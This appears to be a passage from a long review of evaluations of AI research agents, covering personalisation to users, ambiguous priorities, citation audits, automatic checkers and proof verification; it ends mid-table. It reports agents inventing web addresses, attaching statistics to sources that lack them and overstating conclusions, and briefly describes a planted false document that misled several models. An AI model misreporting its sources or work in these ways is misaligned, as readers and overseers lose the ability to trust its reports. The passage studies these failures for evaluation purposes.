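An agent's report can be factually correct and still not suit the person who asked for it. In *What Happens During Autonomous Deep Research After the User Steps Away?*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents take account of what users tell them about themselves. They gave an agent the same task twice and changed one fact about the user. In one task, a student from Suzhou asks for a two-week backpacking trip through Southeast Asia, and the two requests differ only in the last line, which says that the student is male in one and female in the other. The agent then works without human input until it delivers its report.

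Language models that didn't know which version of the user they were reading about judged whether the searches and final recommendations fitted one version, the other, both or neither. The researchers turned these judgements into a score, which is 1 if each output fits the user it was for, 0 if there is no difference and −1 if the two are swapped. Across 110 pairs of runs with five families of models, final recommendations scored 0.83 and search requests only 0.15.

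The two scores are not on the same scale. A search request is a few words long, with little room to mention that the user is a student or a woman, and the judges saw the requests but not the search results. But another result supports the same conclusion. In an earlier part of the study, agents researched the same broad topics for both users in 363 of 390 comparisons, though they divided their requests differently. When the researchers changed two facts about the user at once, none of 266 requests reflected both, while 25 of the 29 final reports that the judges could classify did.

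Agents seem to do much the same research for everybody and fit the recommendation to the user at the end. That may be enough if the pages they read cover the user's situation. But if a traveller has two passports and is taking a child, the agent might combine advice on each in its report without having searched for the rules that apply to both together. The study checked only which user the recommendations fitted, not whether they were correct.

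A user who watches an agent's searches will see little sign of whether it has remembered what she told it, which makes the agent harder to supervise. A draft would show her more. In 41 runs, a draft that fitted the user could be compared with a rewritten final report, and 39 of those reports still fitted. But drafts come late. In 84 of 86 runs with a saved draft, the agent saved the first one after its last search or page request, so a user who objects to the draft would probably have to send the agent back to search again.

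There is little evidence that the judges were right. The surviving human check covers 13 items. The automatic method gave a verdict on four of them, and both main reviewers agreed with all four, but the reviewers agreed with each other on only eight of the 13. Liu and colleagues also report figures for 312 items, but they scaled these up from the proportions in the 13, so the figures add no evidence. The judges could classify the final reports in only 62.7% of the pairs. If the rest showed no difference, the score of 0.83 would fall to roughly 0.5, which is still well above the score for searches.

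An agent can also take account of a request without understanding it. Sharma and Suchdev (2026), in *How Web Research Agents Interpret User Priorities*, asked two agents to compare Microsoft and Alphabet as businesses over the next five years. One version of the prompt asked for special attention to long-term growth potential, another asked for special attention to long-term resilience, and a third gave no priority. One agent used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra and the other used Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5. Each agent ran each version six times, for a total of 36 runs.

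Of the 24 reports with a stated priority, 21 focused on it. When the priority was growth, the agents had to decide what that meant. Four OpenAI reports weighed growth against risk or predictability and ranked Microsoft higher, while two Anthropic reports looked at how fast each company was growing and ranked Alphabet higher. Both readings are reasonable, and a user who received only one report would have no way of knowing about the other reading. For resilience, all nine reports that picked a company picked Microsoft, though the OpenAI reports cited its lower exposure to economic and advertising cycles and the Anthropic reports cited its credit ratings.

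The OpenAI agent opened official documents, searched inside them and cited about seven sources per report, mostly the same few each time. The Anthropic agent opened no pages. It wrote from the search results and cited about 35 sources per report, and any two of its reports had only 5% of their sources in common. Because the agents had different tools and settings, the comparison can't show which model is better. It also covered only one pair of companies on one day and produced few rankings, so it can't show how often the choice of criteria changes a conclusion.

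No agent in the 36 runs asked what the priority meant. The earlier rule for when to ask suggests this was a mistake, if an agent can recognise the ambiguity. Suppose two readings are equally likely, a report on the right one is worth 1 and a report on the wrong one is worth −1. Guessing is then worth 0 on average, so asking would be better even if it reduced the report's value by 0.9. In practice a wrong guess does less harm than that if the report explains its criteria, because the user can see the problem and ask again. It does more harm if she reads only the conclusion.

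Other tests suggest that agents rarely ask enough when a request is unclear. InteractComp gives search agents ambiguous questions that they can clarify. According to Sharma and Suchdev, it found that agents often answered before they had gathered enough information. DiscoBench tests requests that leave the ranking criteria open, like the growth prompt. An agent that is well calibrated about facts can still fail on these requests, because it may be quite sure how fast Alphabet is growing but never consider whether the user cared about speed.

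Sharma and Suchdev suggest that an agent should show the user its proposed criteria before it starts researching, so that she can change them. This takes her less time than checking a finished report. They haven't tested whether people would read the criteria or just approve them.

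## Audits of the citations in agents' reports

*DRNOISE* could mark agents' answers because it wrote its own questions. Nobody has an answer key for a real research report, so auditors usually check its citations. They can ask whether the cited page exists, whether it is on the subject, and whether it supports the claim. For the visa fee, an agent might link to an address on the consulate's site that never existed, to the consulate's page about lost passports, or to a visa page that lists the documents to bring but no fee. Only the third check catches all three mistakes.

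Even that check doesn't show whether a claim is true, since the old travel guide does support €60. And if the report gives €85 but links to the page about lost passports, the citation fails even though the fee is right. The audits therefore measure how often someone who follows a link would find what the report claims, not the error rate e from the earlier calculations.

### Invented and dead links

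Inventing a source is the most conspicuous failure, and it has led lawyers to submit made-up cases to courts. Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch measured how often this happens with web sources in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026). They tried every web address that ten models and agents had given in reply to *DeepResearch Bench* (2025), a set of 100 research questions in English and Chinese. When an address failed, they looked for it in the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages, and counted it as stale if the archive had a copy and as invented if it didn't.

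Depending on the system, 5% to 18% of the addresses were dead and 3% to 13% were invented. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro deep research agent did worst, inventing about 15 of the roughly 113 addresses it gave per question. OpenAI's deep research agent gave 41 per question and invented only 3.5%, and most of its dead links had once been real pages. The archive had no record of any of the dead addresses from four OpenAI chat models with search, which suggests that these models were composing addresses instead of copying them from search results. All ten systems date from 2024 and 2025.

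Rao and colleagues call the invented share a lower bound, but it could be too high because a real page that the archive never saved would count as invented. The sample is also smaller than the 53,090 addresses given in the abstract, since the counts for the ten systems add up to 23,269.

In a second test, three somewhat newer models answered 2,177 questions from experts in 32 fields, and 8.2% of the 168,021 links they cited were dead. Claude Sonnet 4.5's dead-link rate ranged from 4.0% in mathematics to 17.4% in medicine. Nearly a fifth of GPT-5.1's links led to Reddit, which limits automated visits. Rao and colleagues checked some of these Reddit links by hand and counted all of them as live, which gave GPT-5.1 a dead-link rate of 8.5%. Counting them as dead would have raised the rate to 26.7%.

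Biomedical agents seem to invent far fewer references. *OpenBioRQ* (Jeong, 2026) gave three open-weight models unsolved medical questions and ten tools for searching scientific databases. Of the 4,863 papers and trials they cited, about 35 (0.7%) did not exist. The tools probably explain much of this low rate, because they return a paper's identification number along with the paper. GLM-5.1 was the exception, with about 15% of its citations invented, mostly clinical trial registration numbers that it had produced from memory. Jeong's first audit overstated the rate more than tenfold because it counted references as missing when the database had rejected lookups after receiving too many requests.

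### Working links to pages that don't support the claim

Onweller, Lumer and colleagues at the accounting firm PricewaterhouseCoopers asked all three questions about the same citations in *Cited but Not Verified* (2026). They ran 14 models as deep research agents on questions from two benchmarks, and each model wrote reports with links. A program then split the reports into sentences, paired each sentence with its citations and downloaded the cited pages. A link failed if its page did not load. A model judged whether each page was on the subject and whether it supported the sentence.

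For the 11 commercial models, at least 94% of links worked and at least 80% of pages were on the subject. The share of supported claims ranged from 39% for GPT-5 Mini to 77% for Claude Opus 4.5. The gap was clearest for GPT-5.4, where all links worked and 94% of pages were on the subject, but only 48% supported the claim. A reader who opens a link and checks only the page's title would therefore rarely notice a problem.

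Newer models did not reliably score higher. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 54%, well below Opus 4.5, and GPT-5.4 scored below GPT-5.2. The three open-weight models produced a report with citations on only 17–40% of questions.

Several features of the method make these support rates look worse than a reader might expect:

- The judge counted a claim as a failure if the page contradicted it, didn't mention it or left the matter uncertain. Most people would reserve "false" for the first.
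- When a citation came at the end of a passage, the program applied it to every earlier sentence in that passage that had no citation of its own, including sentences the agent may never have meant it to cover.
- The judge compared each claim with one page at a time. If a report says that the fee rose from €60 to €85 and cites both the guide and the consulate, neither page supports the whole sentence.

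The relevance check used only the first 5,000 characters of each page, roughly 800 words, so it could miss a fee in a table near the bottom. Onweller and colleagues mention this limit only for the relevance check, but if the support check had the same limit, it would miss the fee too.

The judge's errors are a smaller worry. People reviewed 50–100 of its decisions to calibrate it, though the paper gives no figure for how often they agreed. If 70% of claims really had support and the judge were wrong 10% of the time in each direction, the score would be 66%. A strict definition of support can explain a score of 39%, but random mistakes can't, because they pull every score towards 50%.

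The sample may also be smaller than the 130 questions the paper describes. Claude Sonnet 4.5 produced a valid report for 96.7% of its questions and Claude Opus 4.6 for 93.3%. These percentages match 29 and 28 out of 30, but no whole number out of 130 rounds to either. Each model probably answered 30 questions, in which case small differences between models are unreliable.

In Jeong's audit, a judge read the titles and abstracts of 4,649 real papers that agents had cited. It found that 37.4% supported the claim, 46.7% supported part of it and 15.9% didn't support it. The support rate is therefore 37% if partial support counts as failure and 84% if it counts as success. In one case, an agent correctly reported that a vaccine was about 91% effective but cited a paper about eyes for the figure.

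The main judge, GLM-5.1, was also one of the three models in the audit, but it rated its own citations worst, so it doesn't seem to have favoured itself. Claude Opus 4.7 rejudged the citations and found that 10.6% gave no support. A few people without medical training flagged fewer still. Jeong treats 15.9% as an estimate that depends on the judge until medical experts have checked it.

### More searching, less support

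Onweller and colleagues also changed the maximum number of tool calls, such as searches and page downloads, that two models could make. These are the shares of claims with support:

| Maximum tool calls | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 78.6% | 80.0% |
| 10 | 45.9% | 74.4% |
| 30 | 43.0% | 69.2% |
| 50 | 38.0% | 61.2% |
| 70 | 35.5% | 61.7% |
| 100 | 37.2% | 58.7% |
| 150 | 16.7% | 57.9% |

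GPT-5.4 lost 62 percentage points and Opus 4.6 lost 22. Throughout, at least 92% of links worked and at least 92% of pages were on the subject, so the agents kept finding relevant pages but described them less accurately.

The rates at two calls are the least reliable part of this result because they may come from small samples. The paper doesn't give the number of citations at each depth, but 78.6% is 11 out of 14 and 80% is 4 out of 5, though larger samples could give the same figures. If GPT-5.4 had only 14 citations at two calls, its true rate could be anywhere from about 52% to 92%. The fall from 46% at ten calls to 17% at 150 is more reliable, because those figures fit samples of about 100 or more. For Opus 4.6 the decline is steady, but chance could account for a good part of it.

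Onweller and colleagues think the models' attention is spread over too many passages. The claims may also change, because an agent with two calls can do little more than repeat what one page says, while an agent with 150 can compare and generalise, reaching conclusions that no single page states. *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents* (Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett, 2026) offers some evidence against a simple overload effect. Systems that cited more documents tended to overstate their conclusions more, but within any one system the number of documents made almost no difference. The study didn't vary the search limit, though, so it doesn't cover a range as wide as 2 to 150.

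This seems to conflict with *DRNOISE*, in which agents believed a false document partly because they stopped searching too soon. Both can be true, since further searching can turn up evidence against a false claim and also give the agent more to misreport. Suppose a short report makes 8 well-supported claims and 2 poorly supported ones, while a long report makes 40 well-supported claims and 60 poorly supported ones. A reader who follows every link may prefer the long report, but the short one is safer for a reader who follows none.

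### Audits of AI search answers

News organisations have run their own audits, mostly with people as judges. In a 2025 study for the European Broadcasting Union, journalists from 22 public media organisations evaluated more than 3,000 answers about the news from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. Castanet's *AI chatbots make mistakes with news content nearly half of the time* reports that 45% of the answers had at least one significant problem. Sourcing problems were the most common, with serious ones in 31% of answers, and 20% had major problems with accuracy. Markowska's *Jak sztuczna inteligencja przeinacza wiadomości* (2026) reports similar results from a Polish repeat of the international tests. The judges know the subject well, but their employers compete with chatbots for readers, which may make the judges stricter.

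Jean-Hugues Roy, a journalism professor in Montreal, asked seven chatbots every day for a month for Quebec's five most important news stories and the exact address of an article for each. Futurism's *If You Use AI Chatbots to Follow the News* reports that only 311 of the 839 addresses led to an article. Of those articles, 142 (17% of all the addresses) matched the chatbot's summary. Most failures were incomplete or dead links, which software can detect. The 169 mismatched articles are harder to catch because somebody has to read them.

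The newest of these tests covers false claims instead of citations. NPR and NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, wrote queries based on false stories spread by China, Iran and Russia. Huo (2026), in *AI chatbots may be better than search engines*, reports that chatbots mostly debunked the stories and were less likely than search engines to repeat them uncritically. AI summaries above search results did worse. The comparison with search engines matters because a chatbot that cites badly may still mislead people less than a list of links would. But well-known propaganda has usually drawn published corrections that a chatbot can find, whereas there is often no published correction for an outdated visa fee.

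### Why the rates differ so much

Audit results vary partly because some audits measure how many citations are sound, while others measure how many claims have a supporting citation. *Who is the Agent to Blame* (Hirsch, Wan and colleagues, 2026) did both for AI-Q, an open-source research system from Nvidia. On 50 questions, 88% of its citations were sound, but only 65% of the claims that needed a citation had one that supported them. An agent that cites rarely and carefully does well on the first measure and badly on the second.

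In an extreme case, *DREAM* (2026) gave Smolagents Open Deep Research, an open-source agent running on Claude Opus 4.6, a citation score under 5, mainly because the agent seldom tied a claim to a source. It scored best of the three agents for factual accuracy and coverage, so its reports may have been the most accurate, but they gave readers almost no way to confirm that.

The main audits compare as follows:

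| Audit | Question | Systems | Sample | Judge | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rao and colleagues | Does the page exist? | 10 models and agents | 23,269 addresses | Web request and archive search | 3–13% invented, 5–18% dead |
| Rao and colleagues, second test | Does the page exist? | 3 models | 168,021 addresses | Web request and archive search | 8.2% dead |
| Jeong | Does the paper or trial exist? | 3 open-weight models | 4,863 citations | Database search | 0.7% invented |
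| Jeong | Does it support the claim? | The same 3 models | 4,649 real citations | GLM-5.1, then Claude Opus 4.7 | 15.9% or 10.6% gave no support |
| Onweller and colleagues | All three | 14 models | 130 questions, probably 30 per model | A model; people reviewed 50–100 decisions | Commercial models: 94–100% of links worked, 39–77% of claims had support |
| Hirsch and colleagues | Does each claim have a citation that supports it? | 3 open-source systems | 20 questions | GPT-5 mini; people labelled 50 sentences | 59%, 29% and 7% did |
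| Singha Roy and colleagues | Does a conclusion go beyond the cited pages? | 7 systems | 5,674 conclusions | A model | From about 25% (GPT-5.6 Sol) to 85–93% (Gemini Deep Research) did |
| Castanet, on the broadcasters' study | Is the answer sound? | 4 chatbots | Over 3,000 answers | Journalists | 31% had serious sourcing problems |
| Futurism, on Roy's test | Does the link lead to a matching article? | 7 chatbots | 839 addresses | One professor | 17% did |

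Rao and colleagues also quote results from two benchmarks. On DeepResearch Bench, 78–94% of citations supported their claims, far more than in the PricewaterhouseCoopers audit, which took some of its questions from the same benchmark. On DRACO, another test of research agents, the figures were 65% for citation quality and 68% for accuracy. Most of that gap could come from how partial support is counted, since that choice moves Jeong's figure from 37% to 84%.

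The kind of claim checked also matters. Singha Roy and colleagues looked only at a report's main conclusions, which are the hardest sentences to support. For each conclusion, one program searched the cited pages for supporting evidence and another searched for evidence that limited or contradicted it. A judge then scored the conclusion from 1 (faithful) to 5 (misleading). One report concluded that a newer method of generating images looked more promising than the usual one. A check for any supporting evidence would have passed this conclusion, because a cited paper found that people preferred the newer method's pictures. But the same paper also reported that the newer method scored lower on a standard test.

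GPT-5.6 Luna, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 are among the newest systems in any of the audits. Depending on the question set, Luna materially overstated 23–32% of its conclusions, Sol 25–27%, and Opus 45–54%. Singha Roy and colleagues argue that agents overstate less when they engage with whole documents. But Luna opened only 19% of the pages it cited and still overstated less than most of the other systems, so opening few pages can't explain the differences between them.

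### Finding, reading or combining

An agent can make mistakes when it looks for evidence, reads a page, or combines what it has read. Yu and colleagues found that search agents and report agents have different weak points. On their 403 search tasks, the judge flagged MiroThinker-30B 123 times for failures in finding evidence, such as weak queries, fruitless detours and stopping too early. It flagged the model 84 times for failures in reading, such as relying on snippets or overlooking something it had already retrieved. For GPT-5-mini, the counts were 246 and 44.

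In 100 reports from each of two research systems, the problems came from combining the material they had gathered. Step Deep Research included claims that its evidence didn't support in 80 reports, compared with 25 for Open Deep Research. But Open Deep Research drifted from the user's instructions in 51 reports, compared with 7 for Step Deep Research. The contrast with search agents comes partly from the method, because the judge could classify reports only by mistakes in combining material and had no category for a page that the agent never found.

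Hirsch and colleagues traced mistakes through the three open-source systems in more detail. In each system, one agent searches and summarises pages, another turns the summaries into notes, and an orchestrator agent assembles the final report. The researchers compared each agent's sentences with what that agent had received.

Agents that condensed one page at a time made mistakes in 1–15% of their output. The rate was much higher when agents had to merge several pages. In AI-Q, 4% of excerpts from single pages were faulty, compared with 62% of summaries of all the pages from one search and 71% of the notes based on those summaries.

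Most mistakes in the final reports were nevertheless traced to the orchestrator: 85% in AI-Q, 53% in a second system, MS-Agent, and all of them in a third, TrajectoryKit. The tracing method overstates the orchestrator's share because it works backwards from the finished report and stops at the first agent it finds that made a mistake. If an earlier agent invented a claim and the orchestrator then dropped its citation, the method attributes the mistake only to the orchestrator.

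The kind of mistake matters as much as the stage at which it occurs. About 70% of the orchestrator's mistakes in AI-Q concerned citations, such as leaving one out or relying on a note that had none. Those sentences were true to what the orchestrator had read but hard for a reader to check. In TrajectoryKit, which runs a small model at every stage, 95% of the mistakes were invented content. The model often attached a precise statistic to a source that didn't contain it. Hirsch and colleagues think the model's strength explains this difference better than the system's design, but they didn't test the same system with different models.

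One small experiment supports the idea that merging does damage. When Hirsch and colleagues gave AI-Q's orchestrator excerpts from the original pages instead of another agent's notes, the share of supported claims rose from 65% to 70%, and the share of sound citations rose from 88% to 94%. The gain in supported claims could be chance, because the standard errors on those two figures are about four points each.

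Some recent evidence suggests that searching also makes an agent judge its sources less well. *DRNOISE* found that GPT-5.4 did much better when it received every record at the start. *Language Models Make New Research Sound Old* (2026) reports something similar for Astra, a newer OpenAI model, on research questions taken from accepted papers. Astra described 8% of the questions as still open when it searched for earlier work itself, and 30% when it received the same papers without searching. Even with the papers supplied, independent checks rejected 26 of 38 claims that one of them nearly matched the question. Because there were so few cases, the paper's range for that share runs from 38% to 100%.

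A reviewer has to go back to the original pages to catch mistakes that an agent made while searching. Hirsch and colleagues describe a case in which the searching agent made up a claim and the other two agents passed it on unchanged, so comparing the report with the notes would not have revealed the error.

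## Automatic checkers in place of a human one

Checking the original pages takes a person a long time, so developers have built software to do it. It works best when an answer is hard to find but easy to check. A Sudoku can take an hour to solve, but anyone can confirm the solution in a minute. Wei calls this the asymmetry of verification in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, and adds that it can also run the other way, since fact-checking an essay may take longer than writing it.

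### Answers that are easy to check

According to *Improving and Evaluating Open Deep Research Agents* (2025), people wrote the 1,266 questions in BrowseComp, a test for web agents, to be hard to solve but to have short answers that are easy to verify. *Pushing Test-Time Scaling Limits of Deep Search with Asymmetric Verification* (Zeng, He and colleagues, 2025) gives an example that asks for a video game released in 1992. The first game in its series appeared in a famous record book, the third inspired a later sequel, and the fifth was the first with a Chinese dub. An agent may have to search through a great many series to find the game, but it can check a suggested answer just by looking up the clues.

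GLM-4.5, an open-weight model, needed about 75 tool calls on average to find an answer to a BrowseComp question and 18 to check one. On GAIA, where the questions are easier, it needed 17 and 11, a much smaller difference.

The clues are a good test because they don't depend on how the agent reached its answer. If a misleading page led it to the wrong game, that game probably won't match all the clues.

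Zeng and colleagues measured how much such a check helps on a sample of 100 BrowseComp questions. Eight runs of GLM-4.5 followed by a majority vote got 35.7% right. Another 24 runs used about 560 more tool calls and raised the score to 40.8%. Having the same model check the original eight answers instead, and weighting the votes by its confidence in each, used only about 100 more calls and raised the score to 45%. The sample is too small to be sure that 45% is better than 40.8%, but the check clearly needed fewer calls, and a second model showed the same pattern. Even so, GLM-4.5 found the right answer at least once in 32 runs on 67% of the questions, so it often had the answer but failed to recognise it.

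The visa fee is a much simpler question, but it is harder to check in this way. *K-BrowseComp* (2026), a Korean test of the same kind, requires every question to have a single answer that doesn't change over time, and the fee changed in March. The question also contains no clues. A checker that searches for evidence of a €60 fee will find the travel guide and accept the answer.

Wei suggests doing some work in advance for such cases, like writing an answer key for an exam. Someone could list the official fee page for every country once, and a program could then check each fee against the right page.

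Automatic checking doesn't work for a judgement drawn from conflicting sources, such as the claim that most studies find no effect, because the checker would have to repeat the original work.

### DeepVerifier: three small questions instead of one large one

In *Inference-Time Scaling of Verification*, Wan, Fang and colleagues (2026) built DeepVerifier, a checker meant to check work without redoing all of it. They first had an agent running on Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempt 90 research tasks. Two annotators compared its failed runs with human solutions, recorded 555 mistakes and sorted them into thirteen kinds. The largest group involved finding sources, such as consulting the wrong evidence.

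DeepVerifier uses this list to decide where to look:

1. A model summarises the agent's run, noting which source it visited at each step and what it found there. The full records average 8.2 million tokens, more than a model can read at once.
2. The model compares the summary with the list of known mistakes and marks suspicious behaviour.
3. It writes up to three follow-up questions that outside evidence can settle, such as whether a source really contains a certain claim.
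4. A search agent answers them.
5. A judge model scores the original answer from 1 to 4. A score of 1 or 2 sends the agent back to try again, with advice on what to do differently.

In the visa example, the second step might be to flag that the agent had relied on a travel guide, and the third might be to ask what fee the consulate's own page lists.

Wan and colleagues compared DeepVerifier with two simpler checkers on web tasks from GAIA. They report percentages, but these match whole numbers out of 90 tasks, of which the agent had got 48 right and 42 wrong:

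| Checker | Wrong answers it rejected | Right answers it rejected | Share of accepted answers that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 of 42 | 0 of 48 | 47% |
| A judge that runs no new searches | 6 of 42 | 0 of 48 | 43% |
| A search agent that checks the whole answer | 20 of 42 | 3 of 48 | 33% |
| DeepVerifier | 30 of 42 | 10 of 48 | 24% |

The researchers emphasise the F1 score, which combines the share of wrong answers a checker rejects with the share of its rejections that are justified. DeepVerifier scored 73, against 62 for the search agent and 25 for the judge. Its lead in correct decisions is much smaller, at 68 of 90 against 65 for the search agent. The main difference is that DeepVerifier is stricter. It caught ten more wrong answers than the search agent but also rejected seven more right ones, which is worthwhile if a wrong answer does serious harm and retrying is easy.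 But about a quarter of the answers it accepted were wrong, and those errors would remain if nobody reviewed them.

Retrying helped up to a point. On all 165 GAIA tasks, accuracy rose from about 52% to 60% by the fourth round, then slipped to about 59%. On BrowseComp, it rose from 5% to 10% and ended at 9%. With GPT-4.1 in place of Claude, the best round on GAIA added only three points. The scores slip because the judge keeps rejecting some right answers, and the agent then replaces them with wrong ones. The agent also never retries a wrong answer that the judge accepts.

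Claude 3.7 Sonnet is several generations old, and newer models make different mistakes. The list of mistakes came from one agent, so it would need updating too.

### Marco DeepResearch: checking in training and in use

An agent that tries again may do better even without a checker. *Marco DeepResearch* (Zhu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) separates the effect of retrying from the effect of checking. The Alibaba team added checks at three stages to their agent, a small model with about 8 billion parameters.

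The first check is that each training question has exactly one right answer, since otherwise training would penalize the model for valid answers. One program writes a question with two or three clues, and another searches for a different answer that fits them all. If it finds one, a third program adds a clue, and the process repeats for up to ten rounds. Zhu and colleagues reviewed 100 of their finished questions by hand and found a clear mismatch between question and answer in fewer than ten. Training on checked questions instead of unchecked ones raised scores by one to two points on three tests and lowered the BrowseComp score by 0.4.

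The model was also trained on example runs in which a separate agent checks each intermediate result and sends faulty ones back. This training added between 0.2 and 5.2 points, depending on the test.

The largest gains came from checking during use. The finished agent may make up to 600 tool calls on one question. If it gets stuck, it deletes its history and starts again from the question alone. It also checks each answer it proposes, and at the end it compares all of them. These are its scores, in percent:

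| | GAIA | xBench-DeepSearch | BrowseComp, 200 questions | BrowseComp in Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained model | 61.2 | 75.0 | 17.3 | 29.3 |
| With fresh starts | 61.5 | 72.0 | 23.7 | 38.9 |
| With fresh starts and checks | 69.9 | 82.0 | 32.3 | 47.1 |

On BrowseComp, fresh starts account for 6 of the 15 points gained, so checking doesn't explain the whole gain. On GAIA, almost all of the gain comes from checking. Some of that may still come from extra attempts, because an agent that rejects its own answer keeps looking.

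Marco still gets about two-thirds of the BrowseComp questions wrong. All four tests use questions with short answers and an answer key, where checking ought to work best, so the results don't show that the same method would improve a long report.

### Checkers that make the same mistakes

In both systems the model that does the work also checks it, so errors shared by the two roles get through, as in the earlier arithmetic. DeepVerifier's test gives some idea of how many. The search agent that checked whole answers accepted 22 of the 42 wrong ones, even though it could look up anything. Wan and colleagues found that it tended to redo the task and be misled by the same faulty reasoning. Using narrower questions cut the number of wrong answers accepted to 12.

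The *DRNOISE* results, in which one planted document misled five models, suggest that a checker from another company can't be relied on to make different mistakes. DeepSeek V4 Flash and MiMo v2.5 each resisted the false document on only two or three questions out of every hundred, and both could answer at least 70 of the hundred without it. So on at least 93% of those questions, both models gave the same false answer. For GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, which resisted better, the same calculation gives at least 45%. If one of these models had checked the other by running its own search, it would often have confirmed the mistake. Shared errors must be much rarer on ordinary questions, where nobody has planted anything.

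### A program that tests links

A checker can be an ordinary program instead of a language model. Rao and colleagues, who measured how often agents invent web addresses, also wrote urlhealth, a short program that requests a page and, if it is missing, looks for it in the Wayback Machine. They let three models use it to find and replace bad links while answering 435 expert questions. The share of links that didn't work fell from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1, from 6.1% to 0.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 4.9% to 0.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Another table in the paper implies that 2.4% of GPT-5.1's links were dead or invented after these checks, which would still be a large improvement.

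The program couldn't classify 10–20% of the links, often because a site blocked it or charged for access. When the researchers opened 600 of these in a real browser, 89% were live or merely blocked.

A model also has to act on the program's results. The smaller GPT-5-nano called the program but kept proposing links the program had already flagged, sometimes for up to 14 rounds, and 7.5% of the model's final links still failed.

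This check is reliable because it covers only whether a page exists, which is all that Rao and colleagues tested. A model can pass it by replacing a dead link with a working page that doesn't support the claim.

### Mathematics and the proof checker

Mathematics has a program that checks much more and is still reliable. In Lean, a proof assistant, an author writes both a theorem and its proof in a formal language, and the software accepts the proof only if every step follows from the axioms and from results already proved. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), an August survey of AI systems that do research, describes such checkers as sound and deterministic. They reject a faulty proof however confident its tone, whether a person or a model wrote it.

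An automatic checker can greatly reduce how much a reader has to examine. In the summer of 2026 OpenAI published results on ten open problems, found by an internal version of its model Astra. According to OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, finding the solutions took about $2,000 worth of computing at the prices of Sol, another of its models. People then wrote the manuscripts with the model, which translated each argument into Lean. A reader who trusts Lean has twelve formal statements to examine instead of 249 pages, according to *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate*, a blog post by the company noze.

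Someone still has to read those twelve statements, because Lean checks only whether a proof establishes the theorem as written. In Lean's natural numbers, which start at zero, 3 − 5 equals 0. A careless translation of a theorem about differences could therefore produce a statement that Lean verifies but that means something other than the original. When noze looked, the release was labeled "agent-reviewed" and peer review had not begun.

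OpenAI had handled an earlier result differently. In May 2026, one of its models solved a problem about distances between points in the plane that the mathematician Paul Erdős had posed in 1946. The company sent the proof privately to independent mathematicians, who wrote a 19-page companion to it.

Proofs in ordinary prose need this kind of reader. In February 2026 OpenAI ran a model on First Proof, a set of ten research-level problems, and conceded in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) that correctness is hard to establish without expert review. In October it released 722 mathematical manuscripts written by AI, only some of which have a formal proof. If they are as long as the ten earlier results, about 25 pages each, they total about 18,000 pages. Producing a proof now takes much less effort than having an expert read one.

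### Whether a result is new

A correct proof of the intended theorem may already have been published. In October 2025 Kevin Weil, then OpenAI's vice president for science, announced that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten unsolved Erdős problems and made progress on eleven others. The mathematician Mark Sellke had written, more carefully, that a website listed the ten as open. Thomas Bloom, who runs the website, listed a problem as open if he knew of no solution. He replied to Weil that GPT-5 had found published papers that solved the problems, according to eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype*. Weil deleted his post.

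A proof checker wouldn't have prevented this, since nothing suggests that the published proofs were wrong. The mistake was about the literature, and the only way to catch it was to ask somebody who knew how the list worked. An OpenAI researcher, quoted by Gary Marcus, said he had been excited about helping researchers navigate existing work. That is a fair description of what GPT-5 had done, and the search was useful to Bloom. But a good search result can easily become a false claim when the person announcing it doesn't first ask someone who knows the source.

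Agents can also make the opposite mistake, as Astra probably did when it described so few of the questions from accepted papers as still open. Software that tests novelty by searching the web is therefore not fully reliable. Many systems don't report any test. Ding and colleagues examined 24 systems that carry out research and found that only 38% described a way of checking whether their results were new. That figure is approximate because the survey's two coders agreed less often about novelty than about whether a system had released its code.

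### Research with no checker

Most research can't be checked by looking up clues or running a proof through Lean. Kirgis and co-authors (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents the research questions behind two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. Two cases is a small sample, and the original authors may have been harsh on answers that differed from their own. Still, the pattern makes sense, because a program either runs or crashes, which gives an agent constant feedback on its engineering, but the agent gets no such feedback when an experiment fails to answer the question.

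Inspecting such work can cost nearly as much as doing it. *From Fluent to Verifiable* (2026) proposes calling a research agent auditable only if

E<sub>verify</sub> ≪ E<sub>generate</sub>

meaning that a reviewer needs far less effort to verify a claim than the agent needed to produce it. The reviewer may use only the agent's output, the sources it cites and a structured record of which source supports which claim. The AI Scientist, which writes research papers, failed this test. Evaluators spent hours tracing its code and logs to find out what it had actually optimised, and their effort came close to that of the original research.

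Better records would make checking easier. In the survey by Ding and colleagues, 83% of the 24 systems released their code, but only 38% released the random seeds or execution logs needed to reproduce a run. Code alone doesn't reveal an invented result, because a sound program can be published with a number it never produced. A log of the run would show what the program actually produced.

Wei expects the gap between checkable and uncheckable work to widen. His "verifier's law" holds that the easier a task is to verify, the easier it is to train AI to do it, because training needs a quick and accurate signal of success. If he is right, agents will improve fastest at the tasks that least needed a human reviewer. The law is a generalisation from past benchmarks, and Wei expects people to make some tasks easier to verify by preparing for the check, as with the list of official fee pages.

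That preparation is incomplete for research reports. Tests exist for individual parts of the work, such as whether an agent can find a fact or whether a citation is accurate, and their automatic judges are imperfect. Ding and colleagues cite a test of models trained to decide whether a source supports a claim, where performance levelled off at an F1 score of about 80%. They found no benchmark that audits the whole chain from the claim to its citation, to the passage on the cited page, to the reliability of the source. An audit that didn't check the source's reliability would pass the outdated visa fee.

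## Records of how people supervise AI in daily use

Automatic checkers still leave many errors for a person to find, and the short, paid experiments described earlier can't show how much checking people do when nobody asks them to. Researchers and companies also have records of what people click, approve and interrupt in ordinary use. These records show how often people looked at the AI's work, but rarely whether the work was right.

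### Clicks after an AI summary

In March 2025, 900 American adults let the Pew Research Center, a polling organisation, track their browsing. Its report *Google users are less likely to click on links* analyses their 68,879 Google searches, 18% of which produced an AI summary.

| What people did next | With an AI summary | Without one |
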